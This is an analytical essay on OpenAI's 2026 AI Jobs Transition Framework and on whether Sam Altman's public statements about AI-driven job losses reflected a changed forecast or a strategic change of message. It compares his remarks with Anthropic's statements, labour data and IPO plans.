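A month before the Sydney interview, OpenAI published its own attempt to combine such explanations, the AI Jobs Transition Framework. The company's economists had concluded that exposure, the measure in "GPTs are GPTs", was "too blunt" to predict which jobs would change first. They kept it as one of three questions about each of 921 occupations, which cover about 148 million American jobs. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a summary on the company's website, gives the questions as follows:

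1. Can AI do a large enough part of the occupation's tasks to matter?
2. Does the work still need a person to deliver it, supervise it or answer for it?
3. If AI makes the service cheaper, will people buy enough more of it to make up for the labour saved?

Court reporters show why the second question matters. AI can do most of their tasks, but the law in most American jurisdictions still requires a person to certify each transcript. Richmond counts a person as necessary when the work requires a licence, physical action or somebody to take responsibility, or when it depends on trust or care. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sorted the occupations.

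For the third question, the researchers asked the model how much more of each occupation's output people would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10%. They also compared what AI could do in each occupation with how people used ChatGPT for work in the second half of 2025. The last two columns of the table give the results as shares of working time.

| Group | Share of jobs | OpenAI's examples | Time on tasks AI could affect | Time matched by actual ChatGPT use |
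|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders | 90% | 24% |
| Will reorganize | 24% | Lawyers, accountants, teachers | 67% | 15% |
| Grow with AI | 12% | Tutors, personal financial advisers | 72% | 23% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | Electricians, plumbers, roofers | 27% | 6% |

Jobs in the first group are highly exposed to AI and have little need for a person, and demand for the work doesn't grow enough to offset the labour saved. Jobs in the second group still need people, but each person can do more, so employment may fall without the occupation disappearing. In the third group, demand grows enough to support employment. In the fourth, none of these outcomes clearly dominates yet, often because the work is physical.

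The framework's main advantage over exposure is that it separates occupations that are similarly exposed to AI. AI could affect most of a proofreader's work and most of a tutor's. More families would hire tutors if tutoring were cheaper, but few publishers would have a book proofread three times even if proofreading were cheaper. Actual use would not separate such occupations either, because ChatGPT use is almost as high in the jobs that OpenAI expects to grow as in those at the highest risk.

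Richmond warns that the groups "are not job-loss forecasts". An 18% share at higher risk does not mean 18% of jobs will disappear, and the report gives no year by which any should. But the first two groups together make up 42% of American jobs, and OpenAI thought employment could fall in both, while it expected growth in only 12% of jobs.

The report acknowledges that the elasticities are the framework's weakest part. A language model estimated them from its general knowledge, not from observed sales. It rated demand for graphic designers among the most responsive to price, yet Goldman Sachs named graphic design in December 2026 as a field where AI was reducing jobs. It rated demand for software developers as similarly responsive, which should put them among the jobs that grow, but OpenAI's summary lists them among those that will reorganize. The figures on actual use also come only from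 consumer accounts, so they may miss much of what companies do with AI.

So far, unemployment has risen most in the framework's group with less immediate change. It rose by 0.6 percentage points in that group between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, and by 0.3 points in each of the others. OpenAI points out that AI's effects might appear first in hiring, entry-level openings or wages. The payroll evidence on young workers is consistent with that, but the framework cannot be used to test it because the framework, too, scores whole occupations.

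### Delay or lasting protection?

Some of these explanations imply that the job losses Altman expected are only delayed. Others describe factors that could protect jobs for as long as people still do part of the work.

| Explanation | What it implies | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| AI fails too often at whole jobs | Delay | More reliable models |
| Firms and customers change slowly | Delay | Time, or competitors that change faster |
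| Most employers use AI lightly | Delay | Wider and deeper use |
| AI costs too much to run and check | Delay | Lower prices and fewer failures |
| People prefer people | Lasting protection where human contact is part of the service | A change in taste, or a large enough discount |
| The law requires a person | Protection while the law stands | New legislation |
| Remaining tasks expand and demand grows | Lasting protection in some occupations | Saturated demand, or AI that does the remaining tasks too |

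Extra demand protects jobs most strongly, but only while people still do part of the work. If AI does 90% of a job, enough extra demand can keep everybody employed, but if it does the whole job, no amount of demand creates work for people in that occupation, because each unit needs no labour. Richmond acknowledges a less extreme version of this problem, in which AI makes some output so cheap and abundant that demand cannot keep up, and thinks it could be critical in the long run.

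Entry-level office workers benefit least from the lasting kinds of protection. A junior analyst usually does not sign the audit or advise the client. Her work is largely the well-defined tasks that AI does best, and the remaining tasks tend to belong to her seniors. Demand may well grow enough to keep up employment in her occupation as a whole, but that does not guarantee that firms will keep hiring beginners. Most of the job losses that Altman expected for this group, but that had not happened by 2026, have therefore probably only been delayed.

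Delaying job losses still greatly benefits people who already have jobs. If an occupation shrank by 5% a year only because firms did not replace people who left, it would take about 14 years to halve, and most of the harm would fall on young people looking for their first job.

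## Did Altman change his forecast or his message?

Altman changed his message more than his forecast. Between August 2025 and October 2026 he kept predicting that AI would take over many existing jobs and that people would find new ones. In spring 2026 he began to stress the new jobs and sound less worried about the next few years. He had strong commercial and political reasons for this change, but the labour data also gave him honest ones, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

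### From the "luckiest kid" to a "painful adjustment"

Fortune (2025) reported in August that Altman had told Cleo Abram, host of the podcast *Huge If True*, that "some classes of jobs will totally go away", but also that if he were graduating from college now he would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history". Fore (2025) recalled in *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried* that he thought a graduate of 2035 "could very well" be leaving on a spaceship to explore the solar system, in a "super well-paid" job. This is one of his few remarks about work that names a year, but it can't be refuted because he said only that it "could" happen.

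A month later, OpenAI sounded more optimistic than Altman had. Its *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025) introduced a certificate in AI skills and a platform to match employers with people who have those skills. The company wrote that workers should be able to trust AI assistants to "empower—not replace—them", and that it could not predict "X jobs by Y date". It did promise to certify 10 million Americans by 2030.

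In the same paper, OpenAI imagined customer support agents becoming "customer care specialists", who would make the decisions while ChatGPT drafted replies and summarised cases. It called such examples "illustrative, not predictive". But that same month, Altman told Tucker Carlson that many support workers would lose their jobs. In the paper's main text, OpenAI also claimed that the data on software engineering told "a different story" from replacement. Only in a footnote did it give the estimate from the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which was then a 13% relative decline in employment for young workers in exposed occupations. It did call this "important early evidence" and promise to come back to it.

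On *The Tonight Show* in December 2025, Altman told Jimmy Fallon that jobs might change over "pretty fast", but that he had "no doubt" people would find new ones. That month he also said he was "not a long-term jobs doomer". This did not rule out trouble in the short term, which he described on 11 March 2026 at the investment firm BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington.

His remarks there were the gloomiest of the period. In *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes him as saying that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment", with "very intense and uncomfortable debates". Altman argued that capitalism had always relied on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this would change if it became hard, in many current jobs, "to outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI. He did not think anyone knew what to do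 about it. He also predicted that data centres would hold more thinking capacity than all the people outside them, possibly by late 2028.

### The turn in April and May 2026

On 6 April, less than four weeks after the BlackRock summit, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page plan for coping with the disruption. The company suggested higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", on corporate income and on "sustained AI-driven returns", and possibly "taxes related to automated labor", as quoted by Fortune (2026). It also proposed a public wealth fund and trials of a four-day week, according to Cabili's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund* (2026). Citizens would receive dividends from AI-driven growth, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

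The proposal most relevant to Altman's forecasts was a safety net that would expand automatically. A government could decide in advance, for example, that unemployment benefits will last longer whenever the jobless rate passes 7%, so that people don't have to wait for a new law. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) describes the programmes as "fast-response". Such a system makes little sense unless sudden, large job losses are at least plausible, but proposing it is not the same as predicting those losses. Altman told Axios that OpenAI's paper was a starting point and not a prescription.

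On 25 April OpenAI published its jobs framework. The summary on its website has a section headed "Early evidence does not show a simple displacement pattern". Altman then posted on X, no later than 2 May, that "jobs doomerism" was "likely long-term wrong". He wrote that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people, not build "entities to replace them". Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* reports that he also promised an "amazing life of prosperity" even to those who did not want to work hard.

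The post repeated the forecast he had made in December, when he said he was no long-term doomer, though it drew attention as a change of heart. The quoted words don't contradict his March prediction of a painful few years, but he had stopped talking about those years. The interview in Sydney came about three and a half weeks later, and in July he went further and claimed that AI had so far created more jobs than it had eliminated.

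Later in July, Altman told the podcast *Relentless* that society never got the "four-hour work week" that technology was supposed to bring, and that he did not expect AI to change that. He said people would be "much busier than we thought we were supposed to be" after superintelligence. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to...*, took this as evidence that technology executives had changed their story. Altman's remarks do contrast with the four-day week OpenAI raised in April, but OpenAI had only proposed trials of it. The headline's "never" is also stronger than Altman's "I don't expect".

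In October 2026 Altman sounded more like he had in earlier years. He told an interviewer at Stanford's business school that AI would do "huge numbers of tasks" better, cheaper and faster than people, and would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*). He added that this would take longer than many people expected, and advised the students to start companies while "the playing field is most open".

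The table separates what he said about the near future from what he said about the long run.

| Date | Audience | Near future | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Podcast listeners | A lucky time to graduate | Some classes of jobs "totally go away" |
| December 2025 | Television viewers | Jobs may change "pretty fast" | New and, he hopes, better jobs |
| 11 March 2026 | BlackRock summit | "A painful adjustment" | Labour may lose power to capital |
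| By 2 May 2026 | X | Nothing in the quoted words | "Jobs doomerism" likely wrong |
| 26 May 2026 | Bank conference | Fewer jobs lost by now than he expected | No "jobs apocalypse", but harm "still may" come |
| July 2026 | X | AI net job-creating so far | Nothing in the quoted words |
| October 2026 | Business students | Slower than many expect | AI does "wide swaths" of current jobs |

Altman's view of the long run hardly changed. He expected AI to take over many of today's jobs and people to find other work, as he had said in 2023. But between mid-March and the end of May 2026, his view of the near future changed. He went from expecting pain within a few years to being relieved that so little had happened.

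### The case that the change was strategic

The fullest case for a strategic change is *AI's big messaging pivot*, which the economics blogger Noah Smith posted on Noahpinion on 5 May 2026, three weeks before the Sydney interview. Smith thought the industry had been making a terrible sales pitch, in effect telling customers that its product would put them and their descendants on welfare forever. He wrote that nearly every recent poll showed Americans turning strongly against AI, and that the shift seemed especially strong among independents, whom both parties need. Senator Bernie Sanders was warning of catastrophe. President Trump, who had let the industry do as it liked, was considering whether the government should vet new models before release.

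Nationalisation would be the worst outcome for the AI companies, and a chief executive who predicts mass job losses strengthens the case for it. Smith cites Samuel Hammond of FAI, a policy group, who argued that if AI displaced large parts of the workforce and a handful of companies ran most of the economy, some kind of nationalisation would become "potentially imperative". Altman had himself talked in public about the possibility of nationalisation.

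In late May, Rogelberg reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were each preparing to sell shares to the public that year, at valuations of about $1 trillion. Schneid (2026) reported in the TIME article *Sam Altman Says AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ He Once Predicted Probably Won’t Happen* that OpenAI was aiming to increase its revenue from $25 billion to $280 billion by 2030. That would require growth of more than 80% a year for four years, which voter opposition would make difficult.

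Rivalry with Anthropic gave Altman another motive. Amodei, its chief executive, was the best-known forecaster of job losses, and Smith suggested that OpenAI could present itself as the human-friendly alternative. OpenAI had reason to try something new. By August, its losses were widening and Anthropic had passed it in revenue, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. Altman and Amodei also disliked each other. Amodei had left OpenAI around 2020 because of concerns about its approach to safety, and at a summit in India in 2026 the two refused to hold hands for a group photograph. When Altman, speaking in Sydney, dismissed other companies' talk of an apocalypse, most listeners probably understood him to mean Anthropic.

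Altman's own words also support this reading. Noahpinion reports that he had called other AI executives "tone-deaf" for declaring that their technology would take people's jobs, but a tone-deaf statement can still be true. He also knew that AI was unpopular. At the BlackRock summit, he had complained that people blamed data centres for electricity prices and that almost every company blamed AI for its layoffs.

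OpenAI had changed its vocabulary as well. Smith counted 12 mentions of AGI in its statement of principles in 2018 and two in 2026. The company's mission was still to build AGI, which it defines as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Public relations is the obvious explanation for talking less about a goal that hasn't changed.

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, made a similar point to TIME. He said that Americans felt "quite negative about AI" and that the industry, and Altman in particular, had responded with an "about-face". But he offered public opinion as only one potential reason, and said it was hard to tell whether the industry and Altman had changed their forecasts or were "just trying to change the narrative". Articles that cite him as having exposed a marketing campaign overstate what he said.

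The share sale is a weaker motive than it first appears, because it could equally explain the opposite message. As Smith himself points out, investors and the companies that buy AI may welcome the prediction that it will replace expensive workers. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Would Like the Record to Show AI Will Not Take Your Job*, which called the Sydney remarks "crisis management", suggested that Altman's earlier talk of mass job losses had also been a way to attract investors. If warnings and reassurances both raise money, the need for money cannot explain why he switched. Hostile voters and the threat of government action explain the switch much better.

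### The case that he meant it

Altman had offered reassurance for years before OpenAI planned to sell shares. In June 2023, in the speech in India, he said that people would "find a lot of new things to do", as Fortune (2023) reported. In June 2025 he said on his brother's podcast that a lot of jobs would go away, but that he did not believe the supply of new things to do "ever runs out". Smith suspected a messaging pivot but called Altman's part in it "more evolution than revolution".

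A much bigger change in his outlook came earlier. In 2014 he warned of "a new idle class", and in 2015 he said his job was "to help people destroy jobs". In 2021 he wrote that the price of many kinds of labour would "fall toward zero". By 2023, around the time OpenAI became famous, he was promising new and better jobs. He may have had strategic reasons for this change, but it came too early for a share sale in 2026 to be one of them.

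Some of the evidence for a sudden reversal also comes from exaggerating how gloomy his earlier forecasts were, which makes the newer ones seem more dishonest. The TIME article's list of his past "bold assertions" about jobs includes a reassurance, that the people affected will "find all sorts of new things to do". It also quotes "totally, totally gone" as a prediction about entire job categories, when he was talking about customer support. Gizmodo includes his claim that AI would handle 40% of work tasks "in the not very distant future" in a list of warnings about lost jobs, but a worker who hands over 40% of her tasks may keep her job.

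The labour data gave Altman a good reason to be less worried. By May 2026 there had been no wave of layoffs, unemployment was low, and most occupations had carried on much as before. Anyone who had expected serious damage by then should have changed their mind, whether or not they had a financial motive to do so.

Altman also explained his mistake, saying in Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More* that he "underestimated how jagged these models are going to be". A jagged model is very good at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder to a person. He said he had become more positive after seeing how businesses used OpenAI's products, especially Codex, its tool for programmers. His explanation is plausible and agrees with the evidence on why AI has not taken over whole jobs.

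Altman had already mentioned both obstacles in 2025. In February he predicted that an AI co-worker would be "surprisingly bad" at some things, and by June he was citing society's inertia. He may have known about both and still underestimated how much they mattered, which is an ordinary mistake. Even so, he learned less from the years in between than his account suggests.

Admitting an error usually hurts the speaker, which makes an admission more believable than a boast. Altman's admission drew a good deal of ridicule and gave his critics a quotation to use against his future forecasts. But it did him little harm, because almost everybody was glad he had been wrong, and he still claimed to have been "roughly right" about the technology that OpenAI sells. His admission about jagged models is more convincing because it concerns a weakness in his own product.

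He also kept some of his warnings when it would have been easier to drop them. In Sydney he said that the harm might still come, and at Stanford, while OpenAI was still looking for investors, he said that AI would do wide swaths of current jobs. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation made $250 million available to help workers through disruption. OpenAI's tax proposals would, if enacted, take money from its own investors. But the company gives up little by proposing a tax that the government is unlikely to introduce, and Fortune pointed out that the Trump administration was opposing AI regulation at the time.

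### Anthropic softened and warned in the same month

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it faced the same voters, the same government and a share sale of its own. In May 2026, Amodei argued that if AI automated 90% of a job, the remaining 10% could grow to fill the worker's day. Rogelberg treated this as a retreat as dramatic as Altman's, and in July The Decoder wrote that Amodei had walked back his earlier statements.

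Amodei had retreated less than these accounts imply. Rogelberg describes his 2025 forecast as the loss of 50% of white-collar jobs, leaving out the words "entry-level", which makes the retreat seem larger. In the quoted remarks, Amodei doesn't withdraw that forecast.

In the same week as the Sydney interview, Anthropic co-founder Olah warned of mass displacement at the Vatican. Axios presented this as Anthropic doubling down on Amodei's warnings, while another news outlet described the company as retreating within the same few days. Both descriptions are partly right. Olah was talking about a possibility and gave no date, while Amodei was talking about how partly automated jobs work. A person could consistently believe both statements and nearly everything Altman said in Sydney, including "it still may".

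The companies differed mainly in emphasis. Altman put the good news before the risk, while Olah began with the risk. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so the planned sales cannot have forced either of them to sound cheerful. Anthropic's gloomy reputation evidently did not deter investors. It completed its sale, and by 20 November it had also sold the extra shares that banks may take up when demand is strong, according to a headline carried by EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

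Olah's warning may not have been more sincere than Altman's reassurance, since Anthropic sells itself as the careful company and warnings suit that image. Smith believed that Anthropic's leaders really do expect AI to put most people out of work and see themselves as warning the public. But he thought an ordinary person hears a threat from somebody "working very hard to make sure you are never gainfully employed again".

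### What would tell the two readings apart?

The best evidence would be what Altman and his colleagues predicted in private. If OpenAI's internal forecasts of job losses fell between March and May 2026, he changed his mind. If they stayed the same while his speeches became more optimistic, he changed his message. No such forecasts are public. He has also never given a probability with a date, so outsiders cannot compare his forecasts from before and after the change.

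The timing of Altman's shift offers some evidence, because a forecast based on data should change when the data do. Payroll figures were getting worse for young workers, the group Altman said he had been too worried about. The wider labour market was calm, but it had also been calm in March, when he predicted a painful adjustment. The main new analysis in the weeks between was OpenAI's own jobs framework, which offered little reassurance. The data can explain why he ended up less worried than he had been in 2025, but not why he changed his tone in those few weeks.

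Comparing his audiences gives mixed evidence. If he were only telling each audience what it wanted to hear, he would probably tell investors that AI replaces labour and tell everybody else that it doesn't. He did warn BlackRock's guests that people might be unable to outwork a chip, and he reassured the public on X. But he also reassured business people in Sydney, then told students that AI would take over wide swaths of jobs.

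On 11 September Altman ruled out a public sale of OpenAI shares in 2026, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given "everything happening with safety", as quoted by Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Six weeks later, he gave his blunter forecast at Stanford. This is what one would expect if the planned sale had been restraining him, but OpenAI was still raising money privately, so he still had investors to please.

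As of 1 December, OpenAI expected to go public in the first half of 2027. Its president, Greg Brockman, had earlier also given 2027 as the year, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after too few were interested in its plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. It had raised $11 billion by 7 November, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

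OpenAI's delay in going public is also a reason not to rely too heavily on Altman's explanations of his own decisions. He attributed the delay to safety, after a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic caused alarm in early September. But in August OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff that the company would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. Safety concerns may well have settled the decision, but a delay was likely before the alarm began.

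Altman probably did become less worried about the next few years, and he probably also chose that spring to say so because voters and politicians were turning against his industry. Wildeford's two possibilities can both be true, because Altman has held both a hopeful view and a fearful one for years and could honestly express whichever was more useful at the time.

The share sale may eventually provide better evidence. A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. The strategic reading will become much stronger if OpenAI's prospectus treats mass job displacement, and the taxes or government control that might follow, as a serious risk while Altman tells the public that the gloom is mistaken. It will become weaker if his public account of the danger roughly matches the prospectus.
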